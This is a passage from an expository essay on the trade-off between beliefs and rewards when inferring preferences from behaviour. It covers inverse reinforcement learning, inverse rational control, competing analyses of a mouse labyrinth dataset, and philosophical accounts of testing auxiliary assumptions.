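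In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice reveals a preference only given what the chooser believes. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. An observer who knew that she was alive, and assumed that Romeo knew it too, would conclude that he preferred death to a life with her.

Decision theorists call this difficulty the problem of state-dependent utility. Someone who maximises expected utility ranks options by Σ P(s)·u(s, x), where P(s) is the probability of a state of the world s and u(s, x) is the utility of getting outcome x in that state. Doubling a state's probability relative to the others and halving the utility of every outcome in it leaves the ranking unchanged. A football fan who accepts poor odds on their own team may think it will probably win, or may enjoy money more after a win. Leonard Savage's method of deriving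 probabilities from choices rules out the second explanation by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

Under a version of Savage's assumption, a food is worth the same wherever the rat eats it, and this lets the researcher separate p from f at the junction. Suppose the rat is wrongly doubtful, with p = 0.5 and f = 1.90, and the researcher puts the near site's food at both sites. Now f is 1, and the rat goes near on 94.6% of trials, from which the researcher can infer that p = 0.5. The researcher then puts the usual food back and uses this p and the original 80% to infer that f = 1.90. This works only if the rat knows which food is at the far site and the swap doesn't change its opinion of how often that site provides food.

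Economists have often avoided the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs are correct given their information. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each person also sees momentary influences on the value of each option that the researcher can't see, and then picks the best option without error. This leads to the same softmax formula as noisy choice, but the rat's far visits would not be mistakes. The rat might go far on the days when it can smell that the food there is fresh.

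In *Measuring Expectations*, Charles Manski (2004) proposed asking people for their probabilities instead of assuming them. A student may leave school because they dislike studying or because they expect little benefit from a degree, and a researcher can't tell which from the decision alone. If the student also reports what they expect to earn with and without the degree, the researcher can hold those expectations fixed and infer only the preference.

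People may answer such questions carelessly or insincerely, so some researchers design payments that make honesty worthwhile. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) presents such a procedure for learning an agent's beliefs, assuming the agent has expected-utility preferences. So even measuring beliefs can depend on an assumption about preferences, though a much weaker one than a full reward function.

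### Inferring a walker's beliefs from a detour

Rats cannot report the probabilities they assign, so several groups have tried to infer beliefs and rewards together from behaviour. This requires a further assumption, because different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses examples of short walks through a small grid town with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. In one example, a person takes a long route to the cafe. They may be avoiding a donut shop on the direct route because they know it would tempt them. But if the noodle shop is closed, they may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed, then settled for the cafe.

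The model assigns a probability to each combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise. If the walker strongly believed the noodle shop was open, the detour is most probable when they like noodles a lot. If they didn't believe it was open, the detour is equally probable however much they like noodles.

To compare these explanations, the model assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives the correct new probabilities after each observation, and choose by the softmax rule. It also needs starting probabilities for every utility, belief and level of noise, which Evans and colleagues spread evenly within fixed limits. These starting probabilities affect the answer. In another example, the walker chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe, treating the donuts as a temptation. That figure rose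 when the researchers gave very noisy choice a lower starting probability.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements. When 40 people explained the detour in their own words, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three, and false belief ranked above avoiding temptation. In the example with three walks, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a reported margin of 7 points. That range includes an even split, so the result only weakly supports the model's 0.59. Agreement with onlookers also can't show that an inference is correct, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

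### Learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separate belief from reward much as the food swap does at the junction. They first watch a person perform tasks with known rewards, and estimate which beliefs about the environment's dynamics make the person's actions most probable. They then hold those beliefs fixed and infer the reward in new tasks. The method assumes that the person acts nearly optimally given their beliefs, and that those beliefs stay the same across tasks.

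One training task is not enough, because the fitted model may attribute to the person a belief that any action will take them straight to the goal. Tasks with different goals make this less likely, since a single set of beliefs has to explain the actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the believed outcomes of an action to those that some available action could really produce. This helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

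In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to recover the reward of an agent with false beliefs because it assumed that the agent knew the true dynamics. The two-stage method, which used known rewards, succeeded. A variant of the joint method of Herman and colleagues, which estimated the reward and the beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The two-stage method's success therefore depended mostly on the known rewards.

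The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a marked site. Each of the nine possible sites was a separate task. People crashed often, and their actions were best explained by a belief that the game's physics ran more slowly than it did. A program used these inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose the action that would actually take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully more often, crashed less and rated the game as easier to control.

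The result shows that the slower physics is a useful description of the players, but it is less clear that they *believed* the game was slow. A player who knows the true speed but can't react in time would also act as if the game were slower and benefit from help. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may similarly know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. In that case the error belongs in the choice rule, not in the agent's knowledge, but the same data fit both explanations.

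### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists developed *inverse rational control* to study animals that can't see everything relevant to their choices. The method assumes that an animal chooses the best actions according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. The researcher looks for the internal model and reward that together make the recorded actions most probable.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried it on a simulated animal foraging at two boxes. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether it is there. The animal's state therefore includes a *belief*, the probability that each box contains food, which it updates from the colours and from what it finds.

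The researchers gave the animal wrong beliefs about the boxes. In the first box, for example, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the animal assumed 0.20 and 0.10. Food gave a reward of 1, each button press subtracted 0.3, and each walking step subtracted 0.2. The method recovered values close to the animal's own from 5,000 time steps of actions, colours and food.

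Beliefs and costs can be distinguished here because they affect different aspects of behaviour. A higher button cost makes the animal press less often at any given level of confidence. A belief that food appears quickly makes its confidence rise faster after it empties a box, which changes when it presses. The single percentage at the junction contains no such information about timing.

The remaining errors still show the trade-off. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated one did, and a higher inferred penalty for pressing the button made up for this. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them. When they simulated a second animal with the fitted numbers, it chose each action about as often as the original and waited about as long between presses. With a real animal, whose true numbers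 are unknown, such a close match in behaviour would make the fit look successful.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous movement. A simulated agent sees a "firefly" flash briefly on the ground and has to stop close to where it appeared. The agent can't see its own position, so it estimates how far it has travelled from how the ground seems to move past. Wu and colleagues had assumed that the researcher sees the same cues as the animal. Here the researcher can't observe the agent's perceptions, so the method averages over many that the agent might have had. With 500 trials, the estimates closely matched the agent's true parameters.

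Both versions achieve the separation by assuming a great deal about the animal. In the foraging task, it is assumed to know the structure of the task and can be wrong only about the values of its parameters. It is also assumed to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or in the firefly task by a standard approximation called an extended Kalman filter, and to act optimally or nearly optimally on those beliefs. Kwon and colleagues also fixed the discount factor at 0.99. The researchers built the simulated agents to meet all these conditions, so the tests show that the calculation works but not that monkeys meet the conditions. The same is true of *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), which applied inverse rational control to the behaviour and artificial neural activity of simulated foragers.

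Other work relaxes some of these conditions. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) infers how an agent's beliefs about the rewards of its options change over time, without assuming that the changes follow Bayes' rule. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a program to propose and revise the set of mental variables in a model before inferring beliefs and goals. The researcher does not have to fix the model in advance, but the inferred goal still depends on the model the program selects.

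### Does looking for information reveal doubt?

One reply to the trade-off is that animals show what they don't know by looking for information. Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe a task in which people watch two locations for events. Where they look depends on their changing beliefs about each location, not on the image.

At the junction, suppose a window lets the rat check whether the far site will pay on this trial, at the cost of one step. For the very doubtful rat, going near is worth 0.90. Checking first is worth

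0.9 × (0.32 × 1.97 + 0.68 × 0.90) = 1.12,

because the rat can go far when the site will pay and near when it won't. The rat that is sure of the food learns nothing from the window, so checking only delays its meal and is worth 0.81. With b = 5, the very doubtful rat checks on 70% of trials and the sure rat on 34%.

This separates the two rats only if looking has no reward of its own. If each look gave a sure rat a reward of 0.31, it would check as often as the very doubtful one. Real animals may find looking rewarding. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, monkeys searched a display for a cue about a coming reward, although they would get the reward whether or not they found the cue. They showed interest in this cue even when they had already learned from an earlier one what to expect, so counting how often they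 looked would overstate their uncertainty.

The same experiment had a better measure of what the monkeys expected, which was how much they licked. Their licking suggests that they weren't searching because they wrongly believed that finding the cue earned the reward. They hardly licked during the search, and started about 800 milliseconds before the expected outcome, after the display had gone. When the first cue left the chance of reward at 50%, they licked at an intermediate level if they had not found the second cue. Finding it made them lick more if the news was good and less if it was bad. Licking is the nearest thing here to Manski's survey question, since it indicates an expectation without depending on which option the monkey chooses. Inferring expectation from licking still requires an assumption about how the two are related, because a thirstier monkey may lick more at the same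 probability of reward.

How an animal uses the information is also better evidence than the search itself. After seeing through the window that the far site will give a reward, the very doubtful rat goes to the near site on less than 1% of trials, while the sure rat still goes there on 80%, even if it loves looking.

### Learning curves

Beliefs should also change with experience, which gives the researcher a sequence of choices to fit. Suppose the rat values the far food at f = 3 and starts as if it had already found food at the far site on 8 of 25 visits. Under Bayes' rule, each rewarded visit adds one to both numbers. The rat chooses the near option 79% of the time at first, 36% after 10 rewarded visits and 12% after 25. A rat that was always sure of the far food but values it at f = 0.95 keeps choosing the near option 80% of the time.

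The calculation depends on how fast the rat learns. A slow-learning rat that starts as if it had seen 800 rewarded visits out of 2,500 has the same initial doubts, but still goes near on 78% of trials after 25 rewarded visits. A researcher who expected normal learning would conclude from the flat curve that the rat was well informed and didn't much like the food.

A falling curve is also ambiguous. A rat that never doubted the site but gradually came to like its food more, with f rising from 0.96 to 1.54 and then 1.98, would produce the same 79%, 36% and 12%. To attribute the curve to a change in belief, the researcher has to assume that the reward stays constant.

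In recent work, Jha and colleagues made the opposite assumption, describing the progress of mice learning a labyrinth with cues as a gradual change in internal rewards. Their models predicted actions held out from fitting. That supports the description as a summary of behaviour, but mice that wanted the same thing throughout and gradually learned what the cues meant could behave in much the same way. If both accounts predicted the same actions in the labyrinth, predicting more of those actions would not show whether the mice's desires or their beliefs had changed.

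Healy, Berniker and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning vs. minding*, measured how precisely a learning curve can determine what people have learned. They reanalysed an experiment in which younger and older adults reached for a target while a robot arm pushed their hand sideways with a force that increased with their speed. Late in training, the older adults strayed about 1.2 cm from a straight line and the younger ones about 0.55 cm. The original conclusion was that the older adults had learned less. But resisting the push takes effort, so they may have understood it just as well and cared less about moving straight.

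A simplified version of the model shows how this works. A person corrects an error x with a force proportional to it, and in suitable units the best constant of proportionality is

K = e + √(e² + q/r),

where e is the share of the true dynamics that the person has learned, q is the cost of error and r is the cost of effort. Someone who has learned everything (e = 1) and weights the two costs equally has K = 2.41. Someone who has learned only 60% but minds errors 2.93 times as much relative to effort has the same K and makes exactly the same movements.

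Healy and colleagues fitted a fuller model to practice reaches with the push and to the reaches just after the robot stopped pushing, when people who still expect a push miss to the other side. The fits were acceptable when the younger adults had learned between 65% and 90% of the dynamics and the older adults between 60% and 85%. In the best fits, the younger adults had learned 79% and the older adults 77%, and the older adults put more weight on effort. The curves therefore ruled out some beliefs, such as those of someone who had learned only half of the dynamics, but could not show that one group had learned more than the other.

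These ranges also depend on the assumption that each group's costs stay the same throughout the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that the small sample may have made some overlap unavoidable. Fits to individuals gave average learning of 82% for the younger adults and 73% for the older ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows only that the two groups could have learned equally.

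### Monkeys with a cue of known reliability

Some foraging experiments now come close to the simulations used for inverse rational control. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, monkeys moved freely between boxes that supplied food after unpredictable waits. The study found that the monkeys relied on an internal prediction of reward, based partly on the time since their last choice, and that activity in the prefrontal cortex carried information about that prediction.

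The same study warns against inferring such a prediction from overall behaviour alone. Foraging animals often divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they get from each option, a pattern called *matching*. A simulated monkey that left a box after a certain number of failed presses also showed matching, even though it did not estimate when food would arrive. A method that assumes a rational forager would still assign this monkey beliefs about the timing of food, and then infer costs that fit those beliefs.

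Experimenters can also change what an animal can know. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* describes macaques foraging at three patches, each with a coloured display that indicates the probability that juice is ready. The researchers control how reliable the display is, so they can make the monkeys less certain without changing the juice, the distance between patches or the effort of pressing a lever. If a monkey then avoids a patch it used to visit, a new dislike of the juice is a poor explanation, though the researchers still have to assume the monkey has noticed the change in the display.

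## One set of mouse data, several inferred rewards

So far, most examples of the effects of changing an assumption have involved an invented rat or simulated agents. Several research groups have inferred rewards from the same recordings from one experiment with real mice, using different assumptions.

Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published the recordings in 2021, in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Two groups of ten mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a maze with 127 locations. From the entrance, which connected to the home cage, the path split in two at each junction, leading to 64 dead ends. One group was short of water and could drink at a port in one dead end, six moves from the entrance, but at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had enough water and no port.

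### Five analyses

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) describes the reward as a mixture of a few "goal maps". Each map gives every location a fixed reward, and the weights on the maps drift gradually during a trip into the maze. With two maps and trips of 20 steps, the model has 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers to fit. Giving every location a new reward at every step would take 127 × 20 = 2,540.

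For the thirsty mice, one map had a high reward at the port and the other had a high reward at home. The other group also had the home map, along with an "explore" map that had some reward in many parts of the maze, a very low reward at home and a very high reward at one location close to home.

Later studies replaced the gradual drift with switches between separate reward functions, called intentions or modes. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* makes the chance of a switch depend only on the current intention. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let that chance also depend on the mouse's location, and let the reward depend on where the mouse has just been. Sheng and colleagues used the neural network from their simulation, so switches can depend on the whole trajectory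 so far. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* instead starts from segments that an earlier algorithm had sorted into three kinds.

| Analysis | Data from the thirsty mice | Reward may depend on | How the reward changes | Choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | 200 similar trips of 20 steps | location | gradually, on one schedule for all trips | causal entropy |
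| *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* | the same 200 trips | location and action | abruptly | Boltzmann |
| Ke and colleagues | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | present and previous location | abruptly, depending on location | causal entropy |
| *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs* | segments sorted in advance | location and action | one reward per kind of segment | causal entropy |
| Sheng and colleagues | the same 238 trajectories | location and action | depending on the past | Boltzmann |

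The results for the thirsty mice were:

| Analysis | Rewards found | Evidence of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | water, home | predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward |
| *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* | water ("thirsty"), home ("tired") | predicted held-out trips better than the gradual model |
| Ke and colleagues | water, home, exploration | predicted held-out trajectories better than versions with less memory |
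| *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs* | water, home, exploration | resembled rewards inferred earlier |
| Sheng and colleagues | water, home, exploration | log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out data, against −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues |

The discount factors differ too. Ashwood and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that best fit held-out data. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* uses 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, five times the length of the trips it analyses. Sheng and colleagues used 0.97, which gives a horizon of about 33 steps.

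### Gradual or abrupt changes of goal

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* concludes from its model's better fit that a mouse's goals probably change in steps rather than smoothly. But the two models it compares also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

The gradual model gives every trip the same weights at the same moment. Suppose each mouse wants only water until it drinks and only home afterwards, but some mice reach the port in six seconds and others in ten. Eight seconds into a trip, some want water and others want home, so the best shared weights are a mixture, even though no mouse has mixed goals. The switching model lets each trip change at its own time, which may be why it fits better. A model in which each mouse's goals changed gradually, but on its own schedule, might fit as well. Averaged over all trips, the intentions inferred by the switching model also change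 gradually.

The switching model also allows a separate reward for every action in every location. A reward this flexible can reproduce almost any policy, as the exact-fit formula and its Boltzmann counterpart show, whereas the gradual model's rewards cannot because they depend only on location. In a simulated grid, the switching model predicted behaviour better even when the researchers gave both models a single unchanging reward, so neither could benefit from switching. The researchers attribute this result to their method of solving the inverse problem, but the more flexible reward may also have helped.

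The mouse comparison also slightly favours the switching model, because the researchers fitted it from ten random starting points and kept the run that best predicted the test trips. The test data therefore helped to select the model they were testing.

### A reward for leaving the water

In their water mode, Ke and colleagues inferred a reward of 1.0 for arriving at the port, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving, after rescaling all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They find this reasonable because a mouse that has just drunk must wait 90 seconds for more, so it would want to leave.

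But the model doesn't include the 90-second timer, so it treats the port as equally good just after a drink and two minutes later. If mice often leave after drinking, the fitted reward has to make leaving attractive, whether or not the mice like leaving. The same trade-off between state and reward made a rat seem to dislike a dish that sometimes ran empty.

Removing the 90-second limit would help distinguish the two explanations. Under the inferred reward, stepping out of the port and back in earns 0.9 and then 1.0, while each step spent in the port earns 0.7. A mouse with this reward would tend to keep stepping in and out even if water were always available, whereas a mouse that left only because the port was dry would stay and drink once it learned about the change.

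However, the timer can't be the whole explanation. A mouse that wants only water and knows about the limit gains nothing by either waiting at the port or leaving, so it should be indifferent as long as it is back in time for the next drink. If it clearly prefers to leave, it probably wants something else, such as to get home or explore. The model assigns those goals to other modes, so within the water mode they can show up as a reward for leaving.

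Potential shaping can also reverse the order of staying and leaving, as it did for the agent that moved between places A and B. With a discount factor of 0.97, adding a potential of 0.4 at the port gives a second set of rewards that produces exactly the same choices:

| Move | Inferred reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| arriving at the port | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| staying there | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| leaving | 0.9 | 0.50 |

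In both columns, stepping out and back in is better by 0.49, after discounting, than staying at the port for two more steps. If the model's other assumptions are correct, the data can support that comparison, but not the claim that a mouse finds leaving more rewarding than staying.

Ke and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated agent whose true reward included a bonus for leaving the water. The method recovered the bonus, which shows that it can find a reward for leaving where one exists. To find out whether a timer alone can produce the same result, they would have had to simulate an agent with a timer and no such bonus.

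### Does the mouse remember where it has been?

Letting the reward depend on the previous location as well as the present one improved the held-out fit, and Ke and colleagues concluded that mice take at least two locations into account when they navigate. The structure of their model doesn't support this. When the modelled mouse chooses its next move, the reward for its last move is already fixed, so within a mode its choices depend only on where it is now.

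The extra location makes the reward more flexible, because each move can now have its own reward. A mouse has 379 possible moves, since it can take each of the maze's 126 passages in two directions or stay in any of 127 places. A policy for choosing among these moves has 379 − 127 = 252 free numbers. A reward for each location has only 127, so it could fail to fit, while a reward for each move has 379 and can fit any policy in which every possible move sometimes occurs. The better fit is evidence against rewards that depend only on location, but it doesn't show that the mice remember anything.

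Ke and colleagues found that histories of three and four locations predicted behaviour better still. They suggest that a mouse may not know the whole maze and so relies on where it has recently been. A simpler possibility is that a mouse running down a corridor will often keep going. Models with histories shorter than three locations can't make the mouse's choice depend on the direction it came from, so they will predict its next move less well. As with the worms' passive movement, a tendency to carry on could then appear as a reward.

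The missing timer could also contribute, but only a little, because a running mouse passes four locations long before 90 seconds are up. The longer histories hardly changed which parts of a trajectory the model assigned to each mode, so the division into modes is less sensitive to the assumed history length than the rewards within each mode.

### What a better prediction can settle

Held-out fit does count against the simple account that a mouse's choices depend only on its location. A thirsty mouse passes the same junctions on its way to the port and on its way home, but turns in opposite directions. Under that account, the best prediction at such a junction would be about 50% for each direction. This helps explain why Ashwood and colleagues predicted the mice's behaviour much better than methods with one fixed reward for each location.

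The result rules out a fixed reward only if the state records nothing but the mouse's location. If the state also recorded whether the mouse had recently drunk, a single reward for water and home could explain why the mouse goes to the port and then returns.

With the fuller state, the mouse can plan the whole trip from the start, whereas in the models with changing rewards it plans as if its current goal will last for ever, so a mouse heading for water doesn't consider that it will want to go home afterwards. The held-out trajectories come from the same experiment as the rest, so they don't directly test what each kind of mouse would do if someone moved the port.

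Held-out fit also hasn't settled how many goals the mice have. Ke and colleagues tried two to five modes and found that three fitted best. Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 trajectories, but their fit kept improving up to six intentions, the most they report:

| Number of intentions | Log-likelihood on held-out data |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 |
| 2 | −0.76 |
| 3 | −0.65 |
| 4 | −0.59 |
| 5 | −0.55 |
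| 6 | −0.52 |

They say the results level off from four onwards. They chose three partly to allow comparison with Ke and colleagues, and partly because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, with exploration as a third. These are sensible reasons for choosing a summary, but they rely on what the researchers already knew about the task. On the shorter trips, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* chose two intentions using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

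Sheng and colleagues' model scores 0.08 higher than Ke and colleagues' model. If the scores are natural logarithms averaged over moves, the newer model gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for the older one. Even this small difference may be unfair, because in the maze analysis the network that estimates the current intention receives the mouse's present action as an input. If the reported score uses those estimates, each prediction is partly based on the move being predicted. That could also explain some of the improvement with more intentions, since the network would have more policies to match to the move.

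Each intention's reward is so flexible that the likelihood measures only how well a few policies, and a rule for switching between them, describe the mice's behaviour. It therefore can't test the assumed discount factor of 0.97. The maps that Sheng and colleagues publish describe the policy rather than any one reward, since they show the preferred move at each location and the strength of that preference.

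In preliminary tests, another version of the model had a similar likelihood, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. If a researcher prefers the first version because its rewards make more sense, their expectations about what mice want have helped decide the result.

### Water and home recur, but exploration does not

A finding shared by several models is less likely to come from an assumption on which they differ. All five analyses found rewards for water and home in the thirsty mice, across gradual and abrupt changes, two versions of noisy choice, and short and long trajectories. In the second group of mice, which had no port, Ashwood and colleagues inferred almost the same reward at the port's usual location as the average elsewhere, so the method doesn't find a water reward wherever one looks for it.

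However, the five analyses are not independent tests, because they all use the same ten thirsty mice and describe the mouse's situation mainly by its location. Their agreement can't support an assumption they share. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs* adds little on this point, because the earlier algorithm had already labelled its segments as water seeking, home seeking and exploration.

The paper compares its inferred rewards with reference rewards, which also come from behaviour. Both sets correlate at about 0.4 with an idealised map that puts all the water reward at the port and all the home reward at home, and spreads a small reward evenly for exploration. These figures alone don't show that the two sets agree, because two maps that each correlate at 0.4 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.68 to 1.

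The recurring rewards are also the ones that needed the least inference. The experimenters had restricted the mice's water and put the water port in the maze, and counting visits alone would have suggested that the mice wanted water. The reason for going home is less obvious, and the studies describe it differently. Ashwood and colleagues mention fatigue and satiation, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* calls the intention "tired", and *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs* says the mice return for shelter. A high reward at the entrance is compatible with all of these explanations.

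The findings on exploration are less consistent. Sheng and colleagues write that Ashwood and colleagues had found the same three goals, but the earlier study reported two maps for each group of mice. Its explore map appeared only in mice with enough water and peaked near the entrance. Ke and colleagues found exploration in the thirsty mice, with rewards in areas away from both the entrance and the port. Sheng and colleagues' version has no clear destination. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs*, exploration is whatever remains after removing the trips towards water and home, and its reward is nearly uniform.

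Different data may explain much of this disagreement. Each mouse made more than 100 trips, so the 200 Ashwood and colleagues kept were fewer than a fifth of the thirsty group's trips. They used a clustering algorithm to select trips that resembled one another, which also excluded roughly the first 25 trips by each mouse. Similar trips by thirsty mice are likely to include many direct runs to the port and few unusual detours. The 238 longer trajectories contain 119,000 steps, compared with 4,000 in the short trips, and can include more wandering. The third goal could therefore come from the choice of trajectories rather than the choice of model.

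Ke and colleagues' results suggest that the selection of trajectories matters. They fitted the long trajectories with a simple switching model that they treat as equivalent to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning*. Some of its "water" segments never reached the port, and many of its "home" segments had no clear interpretation. On the selected short trips, the original switching model had clearly separated going to the port from going home. The two versions of the model are not identical, so the difference in results may not be due to the selection. Fitting every model to both sets of trajectories would be a better test.

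Even if exploration appeared in every analysis, it could have several causes. A curious mouse would presumably prefer places it hadn't visited recently, but a model that records only the mouse's last few locations can't represent that preference and may spread the reward across the maze instead. A thirsty mouse that hadn't yet found the port would also wander, even if it wanted only water. Because the mice learned direct routes to the port within the first hour, Ke and colleagues assume that they acted optimally. If the trajectories analysed include that hour, some of the apparent exploration may have occurred because the mice hadn't yet learned the way to the port.

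## Testing the assumptions separately and assigning blame

The labyrinth studies made different assumptions, and predicting held-out behaviour could not show which were right, because a flexible reward can compensate for a wrong assumption. To test an assumption, a researcher needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reward being inferred. Philosophers of science have worked out what conditions such evidence must meet, and how to divide the blame when a prediction fails anyway.

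### Support from outside the test

The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that testing one hypothesis against another requires auxiliary assumptions under which the two hypotheses give some observation different probabilities. The researcher must have good reasons for those assumptions, and the reasons must not depend on accepting either hypothesis or on the observation itself.

Without the condition about the observation, any reward hypothesis could pass the test. After seeing the rat go near on 80% of trials, a researcher could assume that "either this reward hypothesis is false or the rat goes near on 80% of trials". The observation makes this assumption true, and the assumption and the hypothesis together imply the 80% rate.

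Measuring a path with a tape gives independent evidence of its length, and neural recordings gave independent evidence that the worm's state should include the rate of temperature change. A value of b estimated from the rat's choices at the junction has no independent support. The researcher can still test b and the reward together if there are more observations than unknowns, but a failure would count against the two jointly.

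In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), Sober argues that one result can bear differently on a hypothesis and on an auxiliary assumption, which the holism associated with Duhem and Quine denies. The example is a tuberculosis test that may have come from either of two companies:

| Chance of a positive result | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Person has tuberculosis | 99.7% | 99.0% |
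| Person does not | 0.2% | 0.5% |

If the test kit came from Madison, a positive result is about 500 times as probable with tuberculosis as without it. If the kit came from Middleton, the ratio is 198. The result therefore favours tuberculosis whichever kit the doctor used. It is only weak evidence about where the kit came from, very slightly favouring Madison if the person has tuberculosis and favouring Middleton by 5 to 2 if the person does not.

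An experimenter can look for designs with this property. Suppose the rat values the far food either the same as the near food or twice as much, and its discount factor is either 0.9 or 0.66. With b = 5, the predicted shares of near choices are:

| Experiment | Far food's value | g = 0.9 | g = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far site four steps away | f = 1 | 77% | 91% |
| | f = 2 | 11% | 80% |
| Both sites one step away | f = 1 | 50% | 50% |
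| | f = 2 | 1% | 4% |

In the original experiment, a rat choosing the near food 80% of the time favours f = 1 (the value of the far food) if g is 0.9, but f = 2 if g is 0.66. With both sites one step away, an even split favours f = 1 for either value of g. This conclusion still depends on what the rat believes, because a rat that values the far food at 2 but expects to find it only half the time would also split its choices evenly.

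### Repairs that predict something new

When a prediction fails, independent support for a repair is not always available, so a researcher may have to judge the repair by what it leads to. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described scientific theories as having a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that scientists adjust to save the core. He called a series of adjustments progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and degenerating if it only restores the fit to the data.

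*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) recounts how Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to hide the motion. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

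Lorentz and FitzGerald proposed that objects contract as they move through the ether. Popper was too quick to complain that this proposal had no testable consequences. Grünbaum later pointed out that contraction alone would still leave a detectable effect in an instrument with arms of unequal length. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for that effect in 1932 and did not find it. A repair to a theory can therefore have testable consequences that nobody has yet worked out.

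In reward inference, a repair to an auxiliary assumption can often be tested on other choices, because the same choice rule and discount factor usually apply to many of them. If the rat goes to the far site because its choices are noisy, it should also make more mistakes between two foods one step away. If it goes there because the path has cover, removing the cover should reduce the visits, and the researcher then has to run the experiment. Defenders of rate maximisation made a good repair of this kind when they proposed that animals fail to learn the wait after a reward, since animals did look more patient when the wait was signalled. Giving the rat a separate b for every distance would be a bad repair, because it would fit any result and predict nothing about a new distance.

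Lakatos's standard takes time to apply, and a hypothesis may meet it because of its supporters' effort as well as its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend both thought the success of a research programme depended largely on the talent, resolve and resources of its supporters. A reward hypothesis backed by many laboratories will probably receive more successful repairs than a neglected rival.

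### Sharing the blame with Bayes' rule

Bayesian philosophers calculate how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in the reward hypothesis and in each auxiliary assumption. Suppose a researcher gives a reward hypothesis H a probability of 0.6 and an auxiliary assumption A a probability of 0.9, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that the prediction cannot fail if both are true, and has a 0.5 probability of failing otherwise.

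Before the experiment, the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the failure rules this case out. The probability that H is true and A false is 0.06, and the probability that H is false is 0.40. The failure is equally likely in these remaining cases, so their relative probabilities don't change. The new probability of H is

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) = 0.13.

| Probability of A before | H before | H after a failure | A after a failure | H after a success |
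|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

When an auxiliary assumption is weakly supported, a failed prediction counts less against the reward hypothesis H, because the researcher can reasonably blame the assumption instead. But a successful prediction then also provides less support for H, as the last column shows.

The figure of 50% has no effect on the result after a failure, because it applies equally to all the remaining cases. In *A Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), Michael Strevens derived a general formula for such cases:

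H after = H before × (1 − A) / (1 − A × H before)

Here A is the probability of the auxiliary assumption if H is true. The formula assumes that the observation affects H only by ruling out the combination of H and the auxiliary assumption. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this idealisation is far stronger than it appears and oversimplifies the problem. Gershman reports Strevens's view that exceptions are probably rare.

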